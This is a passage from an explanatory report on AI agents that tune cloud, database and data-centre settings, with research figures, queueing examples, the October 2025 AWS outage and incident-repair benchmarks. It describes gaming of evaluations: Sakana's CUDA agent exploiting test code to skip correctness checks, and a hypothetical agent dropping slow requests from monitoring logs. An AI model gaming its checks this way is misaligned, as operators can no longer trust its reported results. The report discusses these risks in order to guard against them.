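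Limits on settings are the easiest to enforce. The operator leaves fsync off the list of settings the agent may change, and ordinary code rejects any proposal that includes it. Writing "don't touch fsync" in the model's prompt is weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction correctly. Limits on results are harder to enforce because a validator can't determine in advance whether a permitted memory setting will push errors above 0.1%. The agent has to measure the error rate after the change and be ready to reverse it.

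Many people would combine these concerns into one score by giving each a weight. Suppose the shop tells the agent to minimise

score = hourly bill in dollars + weight × percentage of failed requests

and the agent finds three configurations:

| Configuration | Hourly bill | Failed requests | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 0.1% | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| B | $32 | 2% | 34 | 42 |
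| C | $30 | 2% | 32 | 40 |

At a weight of 1, the agent chooses C, which fails one request in 50. Raising the weight to 5 puts A ahead of B, but C still wins. A weight of 10 would fix this example, but only until the agent found an even cheaper option. With any weight, the agent will accept more failures if the saving is large enough, whereas a failure limit of 0.1% rules out B and C however little they cost. Liargkovas and colleagues make a related objection to weighted sums of machine metrics. They argue that the right weights depend on the workload and operating conditions, so choosing them just gives the operator a different hard problem. Weighted sums do make sense when the quantities share a real unit. For example, the shop can add server rental to data-transfer fees because both are money.

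Hard limits have drawbacks too. A limit of 0.1% rules out a configuration that fails 0.11% of requests, even if it halves the bill. Limits can also conflict, so that no configuration meets them all. On the shop's slow Friday evening, p99 latency was already 60 ms over the limit before the agent acted. The shop should decide in advance what the agent does when a limit is already exceeded. A reasonable rule would let the agent spend up to the spending limit to restore latency, and require it to call a person if that isn't enough.

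### Telling a gain from noise

After a change, the agent has to decide whether performance improved. This is difficult on rented servers, because a customer's virtual machine shares its hardware with other customers' machines. *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) measured how much performance varies on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using about seven million data points from more than 43,000 virtual machines over 68 weeks. The standard deviation was below 0.4% of the mean for processor and disk speeds, but about 5% for memory bandwidth and about 14% for processor cache performance, both of which databases depend on heavily.

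Measurement noise slows the search. In a simulation with PostgreSQL, a tuner needed 100 trials with 5% noise added to reach the result it reached in 40 without noise. Adding 10% noise slowed the search more than fourfold.

Noise also makes the best-scoring configuration look better than it is. Suppose a tuner tries 50 configurations that are all equally good, and each measurement has 5% random error. The best result will look about 11% better than the average by luck, and a tuner that reports it will claim a gain that doesn't exist. The remedy is to measure the winning configuration again on machines that weren't used to choose it.

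Freischuetz and colleagues did this after running 30 separate tuning sessions for PostgreSQL on identical virtual machines, trying each session's best configuration on ten new machines. They classed 13 of the 30 configurations as unstable, and some lost more than 70% of their performance on some machines. (The abstract gives a higher figure, saying that as many as 63.3% of the chosen configurations can lose 30% or more.) The new machines were working normally. The cause was PostgreSQL's query planner, which estimates how long different ways of running a query will take and picks the one it expects to be fastest. Under the unstable configurations, it rated two methods almost equal, so tiny differences between machines were enough to change its choice, even though one method took about 100 times as long as the other.

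TUNA, the tool they built, tests each configuration in stages. A new configuration runs on one machine. If it does well, it runs on a few more, and the most promising ones run on all ten. TUNA then calculates the spread of the results:

relative range = (highest − lowest) ÷ mean

If the spread exceeds 30%, TUNA labels the configuration unstable and halves its score, which steers the search elsewhere. For stable configurations, a statistical model uses each machine's measurements to remove some of the noise, and TUNA reports the lowest adjusted result as the score. In the paper's example, a configuration handles 500, 450 and 530 transactions per second on three machines. The spread is 16.2%, so the configuration counts as stable. The model adjusts the results to 500, 460 and 520, and the score is 460.

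On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates order processing, this caution reduced speed slightly. TUNA's configurations averaged 1,925 transactions per second on new machines, against 1,989 for the usual method of testing on a single machine, but their standard deviation was a third as large. Two of the configurations chosen by the single-machine method did worse on average than the default settings, although both had scored well during tuning. On a Microsoft production workload of complex analytical queries, TUNA was better in every respect. Its configurations finished in 33.2 seconds, compared with 62.5 for the single-machine method and 79.4 for the defaults.

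These comparisons gave both methods eight hours, but TUNA used ten test machines and the usual method used one. When Freischuetz and colleagues gave both the same number of test runs on TPC-C, TUNA's average was 9.2% higher and its standard deviation 87.8% lower. Extra runs on one machine made the usual method's results less reliable because it had more chances to find a configuration that happened to suit that machine.

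The same problem occurs on hardware the shop owns. On research servers not shared with other customers, eight out of ten configurations chosen by testing on one machine were unstable, and none of TUNA's were. The shop should therefore test on several machines in its own data centre too. In the cloud, it should avoid testing on burstable machines, a cheap type that runs fast until it uses up an allowance. In the Azure study, PostgreSQL lost more than half its speed when the disk allowance ran out, and a tuner could easily mistake that slowdown for the effect of a bad setting.

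### Trying only settings that look safe

TUNA tests configurations away from production, but an agent that learns on the live database has to keep bad trials rare. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) found that 50% to 70% of the configurations two well-known tuners tried on MySQL were worse than the default. Two trials hung the system by assigning more memory than the machine had.

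Their own tuner, OnlineTune, adds a floor. In the earlier notation, but with f now measuring performance, the problem is to

choose x to maximise f(x, w), subject to f(x, w) ≥ τ

The floor τ is the performance that the default settings would give under the same workload. OnlineTune uses the statistical model from Bayesian optimisation to predict a pessimistic value for each candidate and considers only those whose pessimistic value is above τ. Such a value usually has the form μ − βσ, where β sets how cautious the tuner is.

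For latency, the pessimistic value is μ + βσ and must stay below the default's latency. In the earlier example, configuration B (210 ms, with an uncertainty of 40 ms) had a higher expected improvement than A (195 ms, with an uncertainty of 5 ms). With β = 2, the pessimistic values are 205 ms for A and 290 ms for B. If the default's latency is 220 ms, a safe tuner may try A but not B. This protects users from a possible slowdown, but the tuner may miss a much faster configuration.

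OnlineTune starts from the default settings and chooses a new configuration every three minutes. It searches a small region around the best configuration found so far and enlarges the region after a run of successes. It also takes the current workload into account, because a good configuration can stop performing well when the workload changes. In one test, settings tuned for a fixed workload became worse than the default after 75 minutes as the mix of transactions changed.

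Compared with earlier tuners, OnlineTune improved cumulative performance by 14.4% to 165.3% and recommended 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe configurations, but it didn't eliminate them. A tuner that acts every three minutes makes 480 choices a day. If 60% of those (288) were unsafe, a 91% reduction would still leave about 26 unsafe choices a day.

The method's safety depends on knowing the minimum acceptable performance. Zhang and colleagues assume that the tuner starts with at least one configuration known to be safe, and that it can measure or predict how the default would perform under any workload. This is reasonable with plenty of history, but on the first day of an unusual sale the prediction may be wrong, and a harmful setting could then pass the test. A harmful setting could also pass if the pessimistic values are not pessimistic enough. This is a risk with the unstable configurations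 in the TUNA study, because data from one good run may give no indication that a configuration's performance will collapse on another day or another machine.

"Safe" in this work also means only that performance stays at or above the default. Switching off synchronous commit would count as safe because it makes writes faster. OnlineTune also applies some expert rules, but it relaxes a rule that seems to exclude the best configuration. That is sensible for a rule of thumb about cache sizes, but a rule that protects customers' orders has to be enforced outside the tuner so that the tuner can't relax it to improve performance.

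### Scores that improve when the service doesn't

A score can mislead even when every measurement is accurate. In TUNA's tests with Redis, three configurations found by the single-machine method used too much memory and crashed Redis in 30% of runs on average, while TUNA's configurations never crashed it. Yet the single-machine method had the better average latency, by about 4%. A crashed server has no latency to measure, so Freischuetz and colleagues, mainly to plot the results, entered 0.908 ms for each crash, the worst latency they had seen under the default settings. An agent told only to minimise that average would have chosen the configurations that sometimes crash Redis.

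An optimiser can also exploit a flaw in the test used to measure its results. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes code for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that the code ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers then ran some of the code and found that one program, which the company's own test had measured as much faster than the standard version, was actually slower. Sakana acknowledged that its agent had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs skip the check that their answers were correct.

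A tuning agent could exploit similar loopholes. A web server that rejects requests immediately has low latency, so the shop's target counts only successful requests and limits failures separately. An agent that can edit the monitoring configuration could improve its score by dropping slow requests from the log. The shop should therefore deny the agent write access to the monitoring and to the code that calculates the score. It should also watch at least one figure that the agent isn't trying to improve, such as completed orders per hour compared with the same hour in previous weeks.

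Durability needs a separate test because the shop can't detect its loss from measurements taken during normal operation. The shop can set up a copy of the database with the agent's settings, send it numbered test orders, and cut the power to its machine partway through. After the restart, the database should still contain every order it had confirmed.

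## Why tuning several platforms at once is harder

Each experiment described so far tuned one platform: a single server, a database, or one provider's rented machines. The online shop runs on three platforms. An agent that tunes all three has to compare measurements that don't match, work under three sets of permissions and prices, and share control with each platform's existing automation. A change can look successful on one platform while causing problems on another.

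### Measurements that don't match

The same processor load can mean different things on different servers, even within one cloud. Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud*, let language-model agents choose among 21 types of AWS server for scientific programs. Two of those types have the same size label, 16xlarge, and the same 128 gigabytes of memory, but one has 32 AMD cores at 3.6 GHz and the other has 64 of Amazon's Graviton3 cores at 2.5 GHz. AWS counts each of those AMD cores as two processors because it can run two threads at once. A load of 50% may therefore mean that every core is busy on the AMD machine, while half the cores are free on the Graviton machine. An agent that treats the two readings as equal will overestimate how much more work the AMD machine can take.

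Readings also arrive at different times. By default, AWS reports a rented server's processor load every five minutes, while a monitoring program on the shop's own database server might report every ten seconds. If the agent moves traffic at 8:01 and compares the two sites at 8:02, the data centre's figures will include the effect of the move, but the cloud's may not. The agent has to compare the same period at both sites, so it must wait for the slowest source of data.

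An agent can't simply average latency figures across sites. Suppose a shop's p99 latency target is 200 ms, so no more than 1% of requests may take longer. In one minute, the cloud serves 9,000 requests, of which 45 take longer than 200 ms, and the data centre serves 1,000, of which 80 do. Overall, 1.25% of requests are slow, so the shop misses its target, even though the cloud handles 90% of the traffic and its own dashboard shows the target met. To work this out, the agent needs the number of slow requests at each site, not just each site's p99 latency.

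### Permissions, charges and legal limits

Permission to change capacity has no common definition across AWS, Azure and the shop's database server, so the shop has to define it separately for each, with separate credentials. AWS grants permissions through policies that list individual actions. Azure assigns a role over a scope, such as a subscription, and everything inside that scope inherits it. The nearest equivalent on the database server may be an administrator's account that can change every setting.

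An agent that has different permissions on each platform can leave a change half finished. Suppose it plans to remove two cloud servers and raise the connection limit on a database in the data centre. If it removes the servers first and the database then rejects the new limit, the shop has lost capacity with nothing to replace it. The agent should add capacity first, confirm that it works, and only then remove the old servers.

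Moving work can also mean moving data, and cloud providers usually charge for data that leaves. Suppose the shop's nightly sales report costs $40 in server rental on Azure, and the data centre is idle at night. Running the report there would save the $40, but if the report reads 2,000 gigabytes stored in Azure, the transfer would cost $180 at an assumed $0.09 per gigabyte. Billing data often arrives hours or a day late, so the agent may record the move as a success before the charge appears. The agent should calculate the transfer charge from the price list before it moves anything.

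The law forbids some moves, however much money they would save. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (EEA) only under certain conditions. The rule also covers copies, so an agent could break it by placing a read-only copy of the customer database in a cheaper region outside the EEA, or by sending logs that contain customers' names to a language model hosted abroad. Telemetry doesn't show which tables hold personal data, so someone at the shop has to list the permitted locations for each set of data. Ordinary code can then check every proposed move against the list.

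### When the data centre is nearly full

The shop can rent another cloud server within minutes, but adding one to its own data centre usually takes weeks or longer, because it has to buy the machine, wait for delivery and install it. Until then, any extra work has to fit on the existing hardware, and response times on busy hardware rise much faster than the load.

The simplest queue formula gives an idea of how fast. It assumes that requests arrive at random, need varying amounts of work, and wait in one line for one server:

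mean response time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The table applies it to a hypothetical on-premises cluster that can serve 1,000 requests a second. Under the same assumptions, p99 latency is about 4.6 times the mean. The last column shows roughly how long the queue takes to adjust to a new load.

| Requests per second | Mean response time | p99 latency | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5 ms | 23 ms | 0.1 s |
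| 950 | 20 ms | 92 ms | 1.6 s |
| 990 | 100 ms | 461 ms | 40 s |

Suppose the data centre's cluster is handling 950 requests a second and the cloud is handling 4,000. The shop has already paid for its own hardware, so work there looks free to an agent that is minimising the bill. The agent moves 40 requests a second from the cloud to the data centre. The cloud dashboard shows 1% less traffic, slightly faster replies and a lower cost. In the data centre, the mean response time rises fivefold and p99 latency rises to more than twice the shop's limit. Processor load there rises only from 95% to 99%, which wouldn't alarm anyone watching only that chart.

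The agent could miss the slowdown even if it measured the data centre. At 990 requests a second, the queue takes about 40 seconds to approach its new length, so a five-second measurement straight after the move would understate the slowdown. A small error in the capacity estimate also matters a great deal at this load. If the cluster can really serve only 990 requests a second, the queue will keep growing for as long as the load lasts.

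A real cluster has many servers, and when they share one queue, latency usually stays low up to a higher load and then climbs more steeply than it does here. The shop should find its own curve with a load test and set the data centre's ceiling well below the load where the steep part begins. In this example, 977 requests a second would just meet the 200 ms target, while 900 would give a p99 of 46 ms, so a ceiling of 900 gives up little capacity for a large safety margin.

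### Controllers that undo each other's work

The agent is rarely the only program making changes, and programs that each work correctly can undo one another's changes. For example, the agent might move traffic to the data centre to save money. The cloud servers become less busy, so the autoscaler removes some of them. The data centre then slows down, so the load balancer, which divides requests among servers and in this case favours the fastest, sends traffic back to the cloud. The cloud now has too few servers and slows down too. A few minutes later the autoscaler adds servers, which raises the bill, so the agent moves traffic to the data centre again.

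Delay can keep such a cycle going indefinitely. As another illustration, suppose the data centre suddenly receives 60 requests a second too many. Every minute, a controller moves away half of the excess, but its reading is always one minute old:

next excess = current excess − ½ × excess one minute ago

If the agent and the load balancer both follow this rule without accounting for each other, together they move away all of the old excess every minute.

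| Minute | Excess with one controller | Excess with two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −60 |
| 4 | −15 | −60 |
| 5 | −15 | 0 |
| 6 | −7.5 | 60 |

A single controller that moves half of the excess requests based on out-of-date readings overshoots a little and then settles. If two such controllers act at once, the load swings indefinitely between 60 requests too many and 60 too few. The swings would grow if each controller moved 60% of the excess. With up-to-date readings, the original two controllers would have removed the excess within a minute.

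*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which a program responded to a delay by making it worse. Flink, which processes streams of data, runs on clusters where a program called YARN allocates processors and memory in units called containers. Flink requested the containers it needed every 500 ms, and its code relied on YARN replying within that time. YARN took longer to answer a large request. Each time the interval passed without an answer, Flink added the number of containers still outstanding to the original number and requested the total, until it had requested thousands of containers and overloaded YARN.

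Swings in capacity also happen in commercial services. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines an internal report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. During an incident involving the program that manages servers in one data centre, the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell.

The simplest protection is to let only one controller change each setting. The agent can set the autoscaler's target load, for example, and leave the number of servers to the autoscaler. It should also act more slowly than the controllers beneath it, so that they have settled before it measures the result. The Kubernetes autoscaler has a similar delay: by default, it considers the last five minutes of recommendations before it removes copies of a service. This prevents some needless swings, but the autoscaler still gets no signal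 that an agent has just sent traffic elsewhere and may soon bring it back. Slower control also means that users wait longer for relief when a surge is real. An operator might reasonably leave surges to the autoscaler and restrict the agent to changes that can wait an hour.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Reversing a bad change doesn't always end the trouble it caused. In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) described such failures as severe, hard to predict and much easier to explain afterwards. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, recommended the paper to everyone who runs large distributed systems but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

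*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains how a metastable failure develops. A heavily loaded system may be vulnerable, meaning it copes as long as nothing disturbs it. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a bad configuration, then briefly overloads it. The overload sets off a sustaining effect, which creates more work or reduces capacity and so keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has ended.

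In one example, a database can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory, the service can accept 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Most of them time out, and if the application discards late answers instead of caching them, the cache never refills. A tuning agent could trigger this failure by restarting the cache to apply a new memory setting.

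Retries are the more common sustaining effect. Farahbakhsh and colleagues built a small model of them, in which a server can process 35 requests per time step and clients send 30. A client resends its request if it has had no answer after four steps. A short surge passes without lasting harm. But if a surge lasts long enough for every request to wait more than four steps, each one arrives at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step and falls further behind, even after clients go back to sending 30 new ones. It spends much of its time answering copies of requests it has already answered.

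The usual remedy is to turn away some traffic until the queue clears. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this treats the symptom and not the cause, which is a cycle in which components that are stable on their own destabilise one another. In their model, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It also disappears if the server handles original requests before retries, which avoids making clients wait. Both remedies have to be in place before the failure starts, so they are worth checking before an agent gets permission to make changes.

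Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 21, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55%. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. The reports often gave little detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible.

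About 45% of the triggers were either hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and code. Changing configurations is a tuning agent's job, and even adding capacity can trigger a failure. In AWS's 9.3-hour outage of December 2021, a scale-up set off a hidden bug that caused a surge of load. An agent can also make a failure more likely without triggering it. Huang and colleagues point out that operators run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper, which is another reason to set the agent a minimum for spare capacity.

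Xapian, the search engine on which MLOS did so badly, is a possible case from tuning itself. Liargkovas and colleagues say that bad settings trapped the conventional tuners in a metastable state dominated by queues. The p99 latencies they measured fit that description:

| Tuner | First 30 windows | Last 20 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 52.6 ms | 49.1 ms |
| TuxBot | 42.3 ms | 38.6 ms |
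| MLOS | 24.8 s | 80.6 s |
| Simple Bayesian optimiser | 26.0 s | 70.5 s |
| Q-learning | 26.8 s | 88.1 s |

These averages don't prove that the overload sustained itself. MLOS kept trying new settings throughout the last 20 windows, and some of those settings may have caused part of the slowness. A long queue also takes time to drain even when nothing sustains it. If a server has 10% of its capacity to spare, it needs more than 13 minutes to clear a backlog equal to 80 seconds of work, and the last 20 windows covered only 100 seconds. Restoring the default settings and checking whether latency recovered would have been a clearer test.

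Liargkovas and colleagues describe the trouble with Memcached the same way, but in the run they recorded, latency recovered once MLOS returned to good settings. An operator could probably have fixed Memcached just by restoring the old settings, while Xapian might also have needed less traffic or a restart.

Researchers are developing ways to find these weaknesses in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and service emulators to predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) injects faults into software and pieces together how they spread, looking for chains of faults that sustain themselves. Until such tools are routine, an agent that detects a persistent overload should stop experimenting, because new settings add disturbance and make the problem harder for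 engineers to diagnose.

### Failures between systems that each work correctly

Tang and colleagues studied failures caused by a mismatch between two systems that each work as specified. They collected 20 recent public incident reports each from Google Cloud and Azure, and all 15 of AWS's published incident summaries. Mismatches caused 11 of these 55 incidents, or 20%. Those 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also damaged other services. Providers usually report only their most severe incidents, so the 20% is a share of serious public outages, and buyers can't use it to estimate how often ordinary changes go wrong.

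In one of the Google incidents, someone had deregistered a monitor for the system that manages user IDs, and the monitor then reported that the system was using no resources. A separate quota system treated that zero as the expected load and cut the ID system's quota, which caused a major outage that reached YouTube and Gmail. A tuning agent that reads data from several platforms could easily make the same mistake. It needs to distinguish missing data from zero load, and it should never remove capacity because a measurement has stopped.

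Public reports rarely explain such faults in detail, so Tang and colleagues also examined 120 failures among seven open-source data systems that organisations often run together. They found these main causes:

| Where the mismatch lay | Share of the 120 failures | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of data | 51% | Names, addresses, table structures and file properties |
| Configuration and monitoring | 32% | Settings that one system overwrites or interprets differently |
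| Scheduling and allocation of resources | The remaining 17% | Different assumptions about how requests work, as with Flink and YARN |

In 82% of the data failures, the mismatch between systems was in how they described the data rather than how they operated on it. For example, one storage system recorded the size of compressed files as −1, and a program that required a size of zero or more stopped when it read them. Of the 120 failures, 74% showed up as crashes.

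The configuration failures matter most for tuning. Tang and colleagues attribute 60% of the configuration problems to one system silently overwriting another's settings. An agent could raise a memory limit, have the change overwritten by another program's configuration, and then credit the new limit for an improvement caused by lighter traffic. After each change, the agent should read the value back from the running program, because the configuration file shows the requested value, which may not be the one in use.

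Testing each system separately can't find these mismatches, because each one passes its own tests. Tang and colleagues built a tool that tested two of the systems, Spark and Hive, together, and it exposed 15 new discrepancies. The shop could likewise test an agent's change with the web servers, database and load balancer all running, rather than with the database alone.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

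Stale information, interacting controllers and a self-sustaining overload contributed to the outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The cause was conventional automation, not an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a race condition in that automation, which is a fault that appears only when programs act in a certain order.

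DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that turns a name into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes new plans for DynamoDB's DNS records. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor then reached the record for DynamoDB's regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. At the same time, the second Enactor was deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that had just gone into use.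 The record now contained no addresses, and the inconsistency prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | DynamoDB's regional record becomes empty |
| 2:25 AM, 20 October | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the system that manages EC2's physical servers |
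| 5:28 AM | That system has recovered, but network settings for new servers are backlogged |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 PM | Launches of new servers return to normal |
| 2:20 PM | The main event ends |

DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours, but the event lasted more than 14. EC2, the service that rents out servers, manages its physical machines through leases that it must keep renewing, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB recovered. EC2's management system tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established recovery procedure for it. Much as in the retry model, repeated attempts kept the system overloaded after the original trigger had gone.

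The recovery then disrupted load balancers. New servers were starting before their network settings reached them, so their health checks alternated between failing and passing. Automation took healthy equipment out of service after each failure and put it back after the next success. These changes overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which removed more capacity. Engineers ended the cycle by switching off the failover.

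InfoQ (2025) reported that AWS's account of the outage set off discussion about spreading systems across regions and about leaving public clouds. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But separate locations can have hidden dependencies. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region, because a defect made Redshift call a service in Northern Virginia. The outage also affected some management operations for Outposts, the AWS hardware that customers keep in their own buildings. Before moving work off a failing platform, an agent should check that the destination doesn't depend on that platform.

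AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

A tuning agent has the same weakness as the slow Enactor whenever time passes between reading a system's state and changing it. TuxBot's slower model took 9.7 seconds to answer, and a person in review mode might take an hour to approve a proposal. By then the autoscaler may have removed half the servers that the proposal relied on. To block outdated changes, each change can include the version number of the configuration it was based on, and the platform can refuse the change if that number is out of date. The platform has to compare the numbers as part of the write itself, because the configuration could change between a separate check and the write, as happened with the Enactor. Kubernetes can do this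 for its own resources, but for a plain configuration file on a server in the data centre, whoever connects the agent to that server has to build the check.

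## Gains and failure rates measured so far

Most published evidence on savings and failures covers only part of what a tuning agent does. Large companies have reported production savings from automatic tuning, but the best-documented programs forecast demand from past use and contain no language model. Researchers and operators have tested language-model agents mostly on incidents, where the agent has to find or repair an existing fault. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research published up to August 2026, reports comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations or run in a continuous loop. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of agent the online shop wants, one that keeps adjusting a working system.

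### Automatic tuning in production

Google's Autopilot has the most detailed record. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system sizes jobs on Google's internal cloud. Every job reserves a maximum amount of processor time and memory, called its limit. Google may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, so engineers reserve more than they expect to need. Charging teams for what they reserve did little to change this. Autopilot replaces the engineer's guess with a limit calculated from the job's past use.

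The unused part of a reservation is called slack. Jobs under Autopilot had 23% slack, compared with 46% for jobs whose owners set the limits. Taking slack as a share of the limit, a job that uses 540 gigabytes of memory would reserve

540 ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 1,000 gigabytes with a manual limit

540 ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 701 gigabytes with Autopilot

Autopilot reserved 30% fewer resources for the same work. It also cut the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten, so the savings didn't come from accepting more crashes.

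Autopilot's simpler method takes statistics over recent use and gives older readings less weight:

weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

A reading's weight halves every 12 hours for processor use and every 48 hours for memory, so a memory reading from four days ago counts a quarter as much as a current one. For memory, Autopilot uses the peak in each five-minute window, because a task fails if it runs out of memory but only slows down if it runs short of processor time. A more elaborate method runs many variants of this calculation on a job's history and picks the one that would have worked best.

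Two things limit how far the result applies elsewhere. Engineers mostly chose which jobs to hand over, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. Google's jobs also usually consist of many interchangeable tasks, and when one crashes, a load balancer sends its work to the others, so Google could tolerate an occasional crash while Autopilot learned what a job needed. A crash of the shop's one main customer database would cause an outage. Still, Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for over 48% of Google's resource use when the paper appeared, and few tuning systems have a track record at that scale.

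Google has also gained capacity through overcommitment, which means promising jobs more than a machine can supply on the assumption that they won't all peak at once. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that predicts the peak combined usage of the jobs on each machine. On production machines, it raised usable processor capacity by 10% to 16% compared with no overcommitment.

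Alibaba has published more recent results, which Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, collects in a review of 1,794 studies.

| Program | Operator | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Google | Half the slack; a tenth as many jobs with severe memory failures | Limits set by hand |
| Overcommitment | Google | 10% to 16% more usable processor capacity | No overcommitment |
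| AHPA, an autoscaler (2023) | Alibaba | Processor use up 10%; resource cost down over 20% | Not given in the review |
| Combined forecasting and reactive scaling (2023) | Alibaba | Resource use 10% to 15% better | Not given in the review |
| C-Koordinator, which places jobs to limit interference (2026) | Alibaba | Latency 16.7% to 36.1% lower, from the median to p99 | Not given in the review |

The review doesn't give the length of the three Alibaba trials either. Balasubramanian worked alone, used a language model to help classify the studies, and appraised them from their abstracts. A buyer relying on one of these figures should get the baseline and duration from the original paper.

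Much larger gains appear outside production. One autoscaler in the review cut average response time by up to 80% on recorded traffic, and another improved p95 latency by up to 95% on a test system. Balasubramanian points out that such gains depend on the baseline and workload. Improving performance can also raise costs. In a simulation, an autoscaler designed for bursts of traffic cut breaches of service-level objectives to about a fifth of the baseline's, but it cost more to run.

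A planning estimate of 10% to 20% savings on resources seems reasonable for an organisation that doesn't already forecast its load. Results from the language-model tuners described earlier don't justify a higher estimate. TuxBot's median gain of about 10% came from tests lasting a few minutes, and AgenticDB and SysInsight reported benchmark results rather than sustained cost savings.

### How researchers test incident repair

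Controlled tests give the most trustworthy figures for repair, because the researchers know what they broke and can check whether the agent fixed it. But the figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. AIOpsLab, an early benchmark, counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, while another benchmark, ITBench, checks whether the alert has cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a script that only keeps restarting software can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

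Success rates also depend on how many attempts are counted. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 66.3% success rate on AIOpsLab, against 41.9% for the previous best system. Both figures take the best of five attempts. On single attempts at 63 tasks kept out of training, the paper's specially trained model averaged 42.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 41.3%. The single-attempt figures are more useful to a buyer because an agent working on a production system can't count on five tries.

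SREGym contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. For each problem, it installs an application, such as a hotel booking service, sends it traffic, and introduces one or more faults, which range from a wrong network port to a failing disk. Some runs also include brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting, because these happen all the time in real systems.

The agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects. Its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Ordinary code grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Each agent tried every problem three times.

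| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with added disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Stratus is a research agent designed for operations. All three tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, which explains much of the harm from disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was investigating.

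The agents did much worse on the 13 problems involving kinds of failure absent from earlier benchmarks. Claude Code's success rate at both diagnosis and repair was 28.2% on these problems, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and Claude Code scored higher on the new problems with disturbances (48.7%) than without. When a disk returned intermittent read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never proposed checking the disk. In the metastable failures, where an overload sustains itself, no agent identified both contributing causes.

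After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and conditions. Sometimes the agent noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else, and sometimes it recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy. A recovery therefore doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault, just as a fall in latency doesn't prove that a tuning agent's explanation is right.

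### Repairs that have to last

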